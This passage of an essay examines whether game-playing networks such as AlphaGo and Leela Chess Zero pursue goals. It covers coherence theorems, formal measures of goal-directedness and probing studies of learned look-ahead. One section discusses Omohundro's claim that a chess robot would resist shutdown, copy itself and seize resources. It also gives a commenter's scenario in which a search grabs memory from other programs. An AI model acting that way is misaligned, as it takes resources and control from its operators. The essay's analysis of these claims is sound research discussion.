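For the first choice to maximize expected utility, 0.1 × [u(win) − u(loss)] must be at least zero. For the second, 0.3 × [u(loss) − u(win)] must be at least zero. Both hold only if u(win) = u(loss), which describes a player who doesn't care about the result. (That indifferent function fits every policy, just as a reward of zero does, so a useful test has to exclude it.)

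The player also does worse than it could, whether it prefers to win or to lose. If the two positions are equally likely, it wins half the time. It would win 65% of the time if it chose the better move in both positions, and 45% if it chose the worse move in both.

Whether a policy fits a utility function can depend on which outcomes we choose. For example, a player might try to win with Black and lose with White. The only utility function over its own wins and losses that fits this behavior is one that values them equally. But a preference for Black winning also fits if utility can depend on which color won.

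Some versions of the coherence argument rest on the claim that wasting resources such as money or energy is bad for almost any goal. But whether a policy wastes resources also depends on what one counts as a resource. AlphaGo gives up points in endgames it is already winning, which is wasteful only if points matter beyond deciding the winner.

A raw network almost certainly doesn't maximize any utility function over results except indifference when its moves are judged by true winning chances, because it plays both strong moves and blunders. Judging the moves by the network's own estimates doesn't solve the problem, even though it could excuse blunders. The chess networks that Monroe and colleagues tested often played better when a program chose moves by their value output than by their policy output, so the policy can't always have chosen the move that the same network rated highest. At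 most, the raw network approximately maximizes its chance of winning.

Shah doesn't object to restricting the outcomes, but he wants a reason to think that an agent's preferences are about those outcomes. One reason could be that people might deliberately build agents that pursue them, but that is a claim about what people build, which the coherence theorems don't establish.

### Pressure from training

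Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still influences what agents become. One possible reason is that training removes behavior that leads to bad results. Grace calls an agent goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, accepts that coherence arguments don't logically rule out any behavior. The disagreement is therefore about what agents tend to become, and inventing a utility function afterwards to fit their behavior doesn't settle that.

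A later commenter on Shah's post argues similarly about reinforcement learning. Training that scores an agent on later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles. An agent could in theory have an unlimited preference for circular trades, but training would remove it.

Another commenter replied that this argument has two parts. Something has to make the agent care about outcomes, and an agent that does care about them will act consistently if it is capable enough. Coherence arguments support only the second part. Training on results may well supply the first, but then the argument depends largely on the training. To show why caring about outcomes matters, the commenter imagined a class of teenagers trading in a pretend stock market. They don't care about ending up with fake money and just want the prices to show their favorite numbers, so they would pass up obvious profits.

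Somebody else answered that those teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving prices to be set by players who did care about money. This is a fair answer about markets, where traders who lose money have less influence on prices. It applies to an AI system only if training has a similar effect, such as making losing behavior less common.

AlphaGo's self-play network trained under such a pressure, and in AlphaGo Zero the pressure reached the policy through the search. It affected the 2016 network that predicted human moves only to the extent that the amateurs it copied had learned from losing.

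A bad habit can also survive training if it appears only in rare positions or if no training opponent can exploit it, because it then loses almost no games. So training gives us reason to expect the policy to be roughly consistent about winning in the positions that training covers, but it doesn't prove that the policy maximizes its chance of winning everywhere.

One reply to Grace is that if every agent already counts as a utility maximizer, a better argument that future systems will be utility maximizers doesn't help. People instead need a better account of what makes behavior goal-directed.

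### Preferences with gaps

Even with restricted outcomes, the theorems assume that the agent can rank any two options. This assumption, called completeness, is the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation.

Chess gives an example because a game can end in a win, a draw or a loss. Suppose a program has no preference between a certain draw and an even gamble between winning and losing. If it is just indifferent, it should prefer the gamble once the chance of winning rises to 55%. If it still has no preference, its preferences are incomplete.

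This looks dangerous because the program could start with a line of play that wins 55% of the time, switch to one that draws for certain, and then switch to one that wins 50% of the time. Neither switch goes against its preferences, but the program ends up with a worse gamble than the one it started with.

The program can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the 55% gamble, it can take the draw but not the 50% gamble. Still, no utility function represents its preferences, because the function would have to give the draw the same number as both gambles while giving the 55% gamble a higher number than the 50% one.

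A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong because the theorems exist and describe agents that are coherent in a certain sense. The commenter also thought completeness was a reasonable assumption. Another participant considered the reply that one can always fit a utility function by describing outcomes in finer detail. This reply, which uses Shah's construction to defend the theorems, works but gives up nearly all the predictions people wanted from them.

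In practice, the rule also requires a memory of rejected options, which a policy that responds only to the current position lacks. Such a policy could avoid the loss by always making the same choice, such as taking the draw, but then it would look to an observer like a player with complete preferences.

This kind of gap cannot arise in Go if only the winner matters. Going from a 50% to a 55% chance of winning just turns five percentage points of losing into winning. An agent that prefers winning, and that ignores whatever two lotteries have in common (the fourth condition), must therefore prefer the 55% chance. The same reasoning applies to any two chances of winning, so the agent's ranking is complete. Thornley's objection is stronger for chess, or for a Go player that also cares about the margin.

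### Testing a chess engine for consistency

Nobody can list all the preferences of a strong game program, but researchers can check its evaluations for contradictions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this with Leela Chess Zero in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, to find mistakes in a system that plays better than any person who might judge it. Even if nobody knows the right evaluation of a position, two positions that must have the same value should get similar evaluations.

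They used four checks:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that the engine considers best shouldn't change the evaluation much, since the evaluation is supposed to assume best play.
- **Board transformations.** With no pawns on the board and no castling, rotating or reflecting the position makes no difference to the game.
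- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black exchange their setups, and the other side is now to move, the position is equivalent.

For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from a database of master games. Positions without pawns are rare there, so for the board transformations they generated 200,000 random ones, giving each player a king and the same four other pieces. They applied seven transformations to each position and recorded the largest difference in Leela's evaluations. Leela searched 400 positions per evaluation, enough for superhuman play, and used the same scale as AlphaGo. Ignoring draws, a difference of 0.5 on this scale is 25 percentage points in the chance of winning.

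| Check | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

Large failures are rare, occurring for 0.03% of recommended moves, or about 120 of the 400,000 positions. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force mate.

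More search made Leela more consistent, though slowly. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures with a genetic algorithm that modified positions to make the evaluations disagree as much as possible. With 1,600 positions searched per evaluation, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of the ones the algorithm found. They also found contradictions in Stockfish on all four checks, but its evaluations use a different scale, so the sizes aren't comparable with Leela's.

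A bettor with Leela's evaluations would be easy to exploit. Suppose Leela rated a position at 0.4 and the rotated version at −0.2, which, ignoring draws, means winning chances of 70% and 40%. Someone could sell the bettor a ticket for 70 cents that pays a dollar if best play wins from the first position, then buy the matching ticket on the rotated position from the bettor for 40 cents. Either both tickets pay out or neither does, so the bettor is certain to lose 30 cents.

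This is the kind of sure loss that coherence arguments describe, but it comes from inconsistent forecasts rather than inconsistent preferences. Leela may have the same goal of winning in both positions and misjudge its chances in at least one. Nobody offers Leela bets on rotated boards, so the inconsistency does harm only when it leads to a worse move, as with the rook. Passing all four checks wouldn't show that a program had a goal, since a program that evaluated every position as a draw would also pass them.

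### Chess programs and computing power

The choice of outcomes also explains a dispute about whether strong chess programs are goal-directed. Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would need to program these behaviors in, because they would all help it win at chess.

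A commenter on Shah's post pointed out that chess and Go programs have become superhuman without shutting down other programs on the same computer to free up processing power, although they would play better with more of it. The commenter thought a theory of goal-directed systems should be able to explain this. Another commenter suggested that the programs either aren't fully goal-directed or have a fundamentally limited understanding of the world.

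*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) replies to Omohundro that the simplest explanation is that a chess program can only consider chess moves. It adds that assuming an algorithm that also searches over actions outside the game begs the question. It would be unsurprising if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants killed its opponent after someone taught it chess.

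Whether the program falls short of its goal depends on what its utility function covers. If it covers only the results of an abstract game, in which the rules specify every possible move, then memory and processors aren't part of the problem, and the program can be fully goal-directed with no reason to acquire them. If it covers the results of actual games played on an actual machine, more computing power would improve those results, and the program misses an opportunity by not acquiring it. The program's legal moves are consistent with either utility function.

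One commenter described how a program like AlphaZero could take resources without having such a move. A search tree can use a lot of memory, and when a computer runs out, the operating system may close other programs to free some. Suppose the search exhausts the memory early in a game by growing a very wide tree, and the system closes other programs. The search can then use the freed memory to look further ahead for the rest of the game. If training rewarded the resulting better evaluations, the network could learn to repeat the pattern without representing other programs.

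This is a thought experiment, and the commenter conceded that it might not work in AlphaZero, where a fixed formula controls how the tree grows and the benefit might look like noise. It is more plausible in a design where the network directs the search. A programmer could also prevent it by limiting memory.

Even if training gave a program like AlphaGo a habit of taking memory from other programs, because the habit helped it win games, its search would still compare moves only by their expected results on the board. Calling the habit a desire for computing power would require extending the program's utility function to things its scoring rule doesn't cover.

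## When does a utility function explain a policy's behavior?

Shah's construction shows that some utility function fits any given policy, so people must mean more than this when they say a Go program is trying to win. One response is to treat the utility function as part of an observer's description, justified if it predicts the program's moves well and is much shorter than other ways of predicting them. A commenter on LessWrong placed the reward signal in the territory, because the training process computes it, and the utility function in an observer's map, where it may or may not be a good compressed description of how the agent makes trade-offs.

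This claim is too strong for the full AlphaGo program, which scores finished games and uses those scores to compare moves. But it fits the raw network, whose code contains no such score.

### The queen that comes out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this view its best-known form. He distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. One is the physical stance, in which we predict from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. This works well for a falling stone. Another is the intentional stance, in which we treat the thing as a rational agent and ask what it would do given certain beliefs and desires. This is usually the only practical way to predict what a chess program will do.

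Dennett's example came from a designer of chess programs, who said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Knowing this helps an opponent, who can usually chase the exposed queen around the board with less valuable pieces. Yet nothing in the program amounted to an instruction or a belief about bringing the queen out early. Dennett regarded the habit as an emergent property of processes that were about other things.

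*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes two ways a chess program could end up bringing its queen out too early. It might consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to the queen only if it found no good move for them. If its evaluation favors aggressive moves, which small pieces can rarely make early on, it will keep moving the queen too soon. Or it might use weak tactics for controlling the center, which good opponents frustrate until only the queen can protect its knights. The designer's remark about the early queen fits both programs, but it predicts the second one's play only against good opponents. A short description of a policy can be accurate in the games people have watched and fail in others.

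### Fodor's demand for explicit representation

Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions explain anything. Dennett (1988, *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*) recalls that W. V. Quine considered talk of beliefs and desires indispensable in practice, but a "dramatic idiom" and not the material of a science. Jerry Fodor thought it could be made into a science on the condition of "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation" (quoted in Chandler 2000, *On Being Inexplicit*). For Fodor, a desire explains an action only if some internal state has the content of the desire and helps to cause the action. He compared other uses of the word "desire" to calling impure liquids "water", which people often do even though H2O is what quenches thirst.

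Aydede's *Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out the theory behind this demand. To desire something is to have an internal representation that means it and whose role is to combine with beliefs to produce action. In AlphaGo with its search, a plausible candidate is the number that it records for a finished game and then uses to choose moves. The raw network has millions of weights, but Chandler notes that people generally don't want to count connection weights as explicit representations. On Fodor's view, the raw network therefore tries to win only if its internal activity contains something that plays this role.

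Chandler defends Dennett by appealing to biological function. A certain fungus tightens a loop around any roundworm that rubs against it. We say it wants to kill the worm, although it has only a trigger and no inner state that stands for a dead worm. Chandler calls this a tacit desire, because killing worms is what the loop is for. The raw network could have a tacit desire to win in this sense, since training preserved habits of play that searches had found to lead to wins. But on this account, whether the network has that desire depends on its history as well as its moves. The account also handles the queen example badly. Chandler says the chess program tacitly desires to bring its queen out early, but in both of Cummins's versions this is a side effect that serves no function.

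Cummins takes a position between the two. He distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. Even a program with a line of code for bringing the queen out early wouldn't *believe* that it should do so, any more than a rubber band believes that it should stretch when pulled. The program can't use the rule as a premise in reasoning or check it against evidence. Still, Cummins thinks the rules a system executes are essential to explaining what it does. If he is right, "it plays to win" could be informative about a raw network without describing its desires.

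One can predict the next move without settling this. But Dennett's view doesn't specify how useful a description has to be, and several researchers have tried to measure usefulness.

### Goals that are shorter than the policy

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed comparing the complexity of the policy with the complexity of the goal. She asks how contrived a utility function and a set of beliefs have to be before the policy does well by them. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

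C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

Here C measures complexity in bits, and D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point that favors simple environments. So *g* is large when the goal and beliefs are simple but no simple policy achieves as much.

A utility function that rewards a program for making exactly its own moves doesn't pass this test, because it contains the whole policy and so is about as complex. A commenter objected that a policy could never be much more complex than its utility function, since a short wrapper can turn a reward for particular moves into a policy that makes them. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived function that rewards the program's own moves, but not of others. Turning a rule for who has won at Go into good moves takes a lot of further work.

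To count that work, the complexity measure has to include computation. Otherwise, a short program that searches every possible game to the end would play perfectly, and no Go player could score much above zero. Kosoy therefore added charges for memory and for the time spent running and preparing the policy, taking the logarithm of the times but not of the memory. (She later noted that a version without these charges also makes sense in general, but in a finite game with known rules and a known opponent, the short program would still keep scores low.)

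The logarithm matters a great deal for Go. If each doubling of computing time adds one bit of complexity, searching 10^360 sequences of moves adds about 1,200 bits for time, and little for memory, because the search can follow one sequence at a time. Writing out a network with 20 million weights of 8 bits each takes 160 million bits, so by this measure a search that could never be run in practice is far simpler than an ordinary network's list of weights. A strong raw network can still score above zero for the goal of winning, but its score can't exceed the complexity of the search, however many weights it has, because the search plays at least as well.

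*Goals and short descriptions* looks instead at how the length of a goal's description changes as the environment grows, and treats a description that stays short in large environments as a sign of goal-directed behavior. In a maze, the rule "reach the exit" is equally short however large the maze is. In Go, the rule for who has won is the same length on the full board as on the 9 × 9 board that beginners use, but the number of ways to arrange stones rises from at most 4 × 10^38 to 2 × 10^172, and a list of moves for every arrangement would grow accordingly.

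*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure, the complexity of an agent's behavior minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that matches it. For a collection of habits with no common purpose, the utility function would be about as complicated as the habits, so the difference would be small. This gives a way to test the claim that a Go network is an "adaptation executor", though the answer would be a matter of degree.

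Mindermann and Armstrong agree that a reward function is usually much more succinct than the policy, especially in planning tasks. Their result about inferred rewards is consistent with this because it concerns a reward paired with a planner, and it allows planners that do the opposite of what the reward favors. Kosoy's criterion excludes those planners by requiring the policy to do well by its own utility function. A Go champion does very badly by a utility function that rewards losing, and a simple program that passes every turn does better. We can use the criterion to conclude that AlphaGo plays to win rather than to lose because the criterion includes an assumption of competence.

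### Agent or device

Instead of counting the bits in a goal, an observer can ask which kind of explanation makes the observed behavior more probable. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with Bayes' rule. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a function that it optimizes. The observer starts by giving each kind of explanation a probability of one half, then calculates

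P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible goals, and M_device is the same average over many possible mechanisms. Both averages give more weight to explanations that the observer finds more plausible beforehand, such as shorter ones.

The test of the method used a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. In the agent explanations, the system wanted to reach a particular balloon and, apart from occasional mistakes, took a best step toward it. In the device explanations, it reacted to the square in front of it and its own last action. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability each kind of explanation assigned to a path. Lower is better, and a difference of one multiplies the odds in favor of the lower-scoring explanation by about 2.7.

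| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The straight path favors an agent by about 900 to 1. The slow path favors an agent by almost 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely produce such a path. For the path that changes direction, the result depends on which agents the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change partway, but with a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation.

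They mention AlphaGo's policy network without its search as an example of a system that invites the intentional stance even though it only reacts. A mechanical description would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go is simple to state. This remark is informal, since they ran the calculation only on the grid. For Go, an observer would also need to know the best moves in each position, and could at best use a stronger program's judgments instead.

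The remark also doesn't address a problem with how the penalties accumulate. The length of the weights counts against the device description only once, but the goal-based explanation is penalized for each move that it fails to predict. Suppose the network always plays its preferred move, and the goal-based explanation typically gives that move a probability of 0.22, a penalty of 1.5 on the table's scale. A device description with 160 million bits of weights starts about 111 million behind on that scale but then predicts every move perfectly, so it catches up after 74 million moves, or about a million games. If the shortest description is instead a 100,000-bit program that repeats the network's training, and the observer ignores running time, it catches up after about 600 games. By this test, then, a strong but imperfect network counts as an agent only until the observer has watched enough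 of its games, after which it counts as a device.

Penalizing running time also changes the result. Orseau and colleagues point out that if devices are penalized for their computation but agents are not penalized for planning, everything may look like an agent. They suggest a correction, such as doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. The answer therefore depends partly on the choice of penalties, and they present the resulting probability as subjective.

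### Predicting better than random guessing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, don't compare goals with mechanisms at all. They ask how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness. To calculate it for a single decision:

1. Choose a utility function and work out the expected utility Q(a) of every available move.
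2. Form predictors that follow the exponential rule, with probabilities proportional to exp(β · Q(a)). Here β is the inverse of the temperature, so β = 0 means guessing uniformly.
3. Score each predictor by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the policy made.
4. Take the best score over all values of β, and subtract the score of uniform guessing.

These predictors assume as little as possible beyond a certain level of success at the goal, so a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing it. In the main example, a mouse goes toward some cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. The best predictor assigns an 80% probability to the mouse going toward the cheese and scores −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50% guess. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69.

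Now take a Go position with three legal moves, A, B and C, which a policy plays with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Guessing uniformly scores −ln 3, or −1.10. No predictor can do better than to give exactly the policy's own probabilities, which scores

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ −0.39

The most this position can contribute is therefore 1.10 − 0.39, about 0.70. (The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.) Whether the policy reaches that maximum depends on what the moves lead to:

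| Chance of winning after A, B, C | Best goal-based prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 50%, 50% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 60%, 50%, 20% | 0.77, 0.23, 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |
| 50%, 60%, 60% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the goal-based predictor predicts that the policy will play B far more often than C, but it doesn't. In the third, the policy strongly prefers A, but gets no credit because that preference has nothing to do with winning. In the last row, A is the worst move. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, so a policy that reliably makes the worst move scores as high as one that reliably makes the best. They say one could give such policies a negative score instead.

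### One utility function for many positions

An observer who may choose any values for the three moves can always reach 0.70 in a single position. The test becomes informative when one utility function and one β must fit all positions. Suppose a policy plays one move 90% of the time in each of two positions, and that this move has the highest win probability by ten percentage points in one position and the lowest by ten in the other. With a separate utility function for each position, the observer could reach a total of 1.41. With a single preference for winning, any β that improves the prediction in one position worsens it in the other, so the best choice is β = 0, which gives a total score of zero.

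In a whole game, the value of a move also depends on the program's later choices, so it has to be calculated on the assumption that the player continues with the same β. The maximum also grows with the length of the game. With 250 legal moves a turn, each turn can add up to 5.5 nats, or about 414 over 75 turns. A good player will still fall short of this. If 50 of the 250 moves keep the win certain and the network plays one of those 50, a predictor that uses only the goal can do no better than give each a probability of 1/50. That adds 1.6 nats, and any further regularity in the network's choices does not raise the score.

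A single β also describes a network's mistakes poorly. The predictor bases the chance of an error on how much the move gives away. But the chess network that Miłosz and colleagues tested almost never missed a mate in one and often missed a mate in five, although missing either can throw away a forced win. Knowing how long a mate the network can usually find would help predict its moves more than knowing how strongly it prefers to win.

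MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping off a cliff. As they made the policy more random, its score fell toward zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But when they searched over many possible utility functions, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares explained its behavior better than the true reward did.

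A similar problem arises in Go if the utility function may depend on the whole final board rather than only on who won. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that the program's score for the best utility function over final boards is at least as high as its score for the best one over results, because its moves affect the result only through the final board. A higher score for boards therefore isn't evidence that the program has any goal other than winning. If the utility function may also depend on the program's own moves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which makes the measure useless.

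### What a good fit establishes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well a chosen formal model fits a system. The observer has to specify the goal, and every goal has close variants, such as winning a tennis match, winning it by some margin, or within a certain time. The paper also objects that the standard model has one agent acting in an otherwise random environment. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

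For Go, an observer can avoid that problem by fixing the opponent and treating its replies as part of the environment. The score then depends on the opponent. Many policies beat a program that plays at random, so winning against one is weak evidence of anything. But two observers who agree on the opponent, the outcomes and the policy will calculate the same number. The measure is therefore relative but not arbitrary, and Orseau and colleagues already present theirs as relative. Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing about the choice of goal, because these measures give no mathematical reason to choose "win" over "win by a little" when both predict the same moves.

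Researchers also want to apply such measures to language models, which may fail at a task either because they can't do it or because they aren't pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate these two causes. It estimates a model's abilities in controlled tests, works out the best behavior possible with those abilities, and compares the model's actual behavior with that. The same approach would be a fairer test of a raw Go network than comparing it with perfect play.

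One can also fit a utility function to a language model's stated choices by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes and finding utilities that predict its answers. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs but have only nine independent differences in utility, so a good fit isn't automatic. A good fit shows that the answers are largely consistent, and the fitted utilities can predict answers to pairs left out of the fit. It doesn't show that the model computes those utilities, or that they predict what it will do when it carries out a task. Naming an outcome in an answer doesn't bring it about, and under MacDermott and colleagues' definition, a system has zero goal-directedness toward something it can't affect. They also warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would reveal little, since that text is its own action.

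### A strong network, a weak one and a table

Suppose we have a strong raw Go network, a weak one that plays almost at random, and a lookup table that lists the strong network's move for every position. No computer could store the full table, but one with 75,000 entries would be enough to reproduce the network's side of 1,000 games. The criteria give these results, taking winning as the goal:

| Criterion | Strong network | Weak network | Table |
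|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | "It plays to win" predicts a lot | Predicts little | Same as the strong network |
| Fodor's explicit representation | Depends on its internal activity | Depends on its internal activity | No |
| Kosoy's criterion | Above zero | About zero | Same as the strong network |
| Agents and devices | Agent at first, device after enough games | Probably device | Same as the strong network |
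| Better than random guessing | Well above zero | About zero | Same as the strong network |

The table gets the same result as the strong network on every criterion except Fodor's. Its size doesn't count against it under Kosoy's criterion, which depends on the simplest program that produces a given behavior, whatever program actually produced it.

The formal measures can disagree about other players because each compares the policy with something different. Take a program that always plays next to the opponent's last stone. If the observer measures how close together successive stones are, the program scores very high on the measure that uses random guessing as its baseline. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably class the program as a device, since a one-line rule predicts its moves perfectly. Kosoy's criterion would give it a score of about zero, because the policy is as simple as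 the goal.

None of the behavioral criteria would distinguish AlphaGo Zero with its full search from a table of the moves the search chose. Dennett could accept this, since the same description predicts both equally well. Branwen's description of the network as a cache also has some appeal, because a perfect cache would get exactly the same scores as the search. But someone who thinks that pursuing a goal involves comparing outcomes would say that the search pursues a goal and the table doesn't. An observer could expose a partial table by giving it a position it doesn't contain, and could rule out a complete table because no machine has enough memory to store one. Neither method works for a network that has learned to answer new positions in a single pass, so the observer would have to examine its internal computation to find out whether it compares outcomes.

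## Is there a search or an objective inside the network?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that AlphaGo can plan without its tree search. He gave his reasons in an online exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report on risks from AI he had reviewed. Garfinkel argued that with the search, the program simulates the results of different moves and uses the simulations to choose better ones. Without it, the network just outputs whatever move its weights produce. It might play as well as a person, but he thought the process behind its moves would be different.

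Garfinkel's test for planning is whether a system can improve a decision by thinking longer, without learning anything new. A chess player can look at the obvious move and keep imagining continuations until they find a better move. AlphaGo does something similar when it runs more simulations. The raw network can't think longer in this way, because a second pass over the same position gives the same output.

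Carlsmith uses a looser definition, in which a system plans if something like a simulation happens inside it and helps determine its output in the right way. A single pass through a network could meet that condition. He took Garfinkel to require also that the simulation improve the system's policy, so that it does better when it faces the same problem again. That isn't quite Garfinkel's test, because his own example of a planner, AlphaGo with search, would fail it. If AlphaGo discarded its tree and faced the same position again, it would repeat the same search and do no better.

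Garfinkel accepted that a network might plan in the looser sense, but only if it had a huge number of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can take in sequence. He thought eight layers would not be nearly enough. Another participant agreed and compared the network with people, who think about a problem for seconds or minutes at roughly 100 sequential steps per second. At that rate, ten seconds of thought would be about 1,000 steps. AlphaGo's 2016 policy network had 13 layers, and AlphaGo Zero's networks had about 40 or 80, depending on the version.

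One commenter replied that search gives most of its benefit after examining relatively few positions, so a network wouldn't have to reproduce a long search. A network can also run the same layers several times. The commenter cited Andy Jones's experiments with Hex, in which extra training replaced search at a favorable rate. But those experiments measured playing strength, and a network could become stronger either by simulating moves internally or by recognizing more patterns. Telling these apart requires examining what the network computes.

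### Reading activations and changing them

When a network processes a position, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. The simplest kind is linear:

prediction = w · h + b

Here *h* is the list of activations. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on positions where they already know the answer. If the probe then predicts well on new positions, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

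McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, an older engine with handwritten formulas for things like king safety, mobility and threats. The probes predicted many of these concepts accurately from the trained network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The concepts became predictable at about the point in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

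A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Material balance is a simple function of the board, which is the network's input, so traces of it could remain in the activations even if later layers didn't use them. A flexible probe may also compute part of the answer itself, so researchers often train the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. Finding a concept doesn't reveal a preference either, because a network that uses a measure of king safety might treat a safe king as good in some positions and unimportant in others.

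To show use, researchers have to intervene, by changing some activations and checking whether the output changes. One common method is activation patching:

1. Run the network on a position and record the probability it gives to the correct move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but overwrite the activations in one place with the saved ones.
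4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

Everything else in the third run stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the overwritten activations. Overwriting activations can also do general damage, so researchers make the same change elsewhere in the network and compare the effects.

They usually measure the effect in log odds, log( p/(1 − p) ), where *p* is the probability of the move. A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%.

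### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) applies both methods to a policy network from Leela Chess Zero. The network's developers trained it on the results of searches run by an earlier model, so it is the kind of network that Branwen's cache claim describes. It has 15 layers, 109 million parameters and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which lets researchers test which squares' activations store information about a future move.

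The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, hoping to leave positions where simple rules of thumb fail. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though no piece goes to h4 until the third move (counting each player's turn as one move).

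To test this, Jenner and colleagues made small random changes to each position and chose ones that strongly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged 0.55.

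They also found how some of this information travels. The network has 360 attention heads, which pass information between squares. One of them, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. About 1.5 million numbers control such transfers across the network. Setting only the number for this transfer to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same head to zero had a much smaller effect.

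Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of the move's square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. The network's choice of first move therefore often depends on what the third move would make possible.

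A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

These results apply to a selected set of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments also don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

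Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Both moves affected the network's choice in some kinds of puzzle. The probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low, though better than on an untrained network, and Cruz thinks this is near the limit. So in some positions, a network with 15 layers can look as far as its own fourth turn, counting the current one. That is further than Garfinkel's remark about eight layers would suggest, but it is still short, and the network can't look further by taking more time.

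Probing and patching gave different results for the opponent's moves. Probes found information about the second and fourth moves, but patching the squares where those moves landed had no significant direct effect when the squares weren't shared with another move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of their puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. Looking ahead in chess normally means finding the opponent's best reply, so this part of the process remains unclear.

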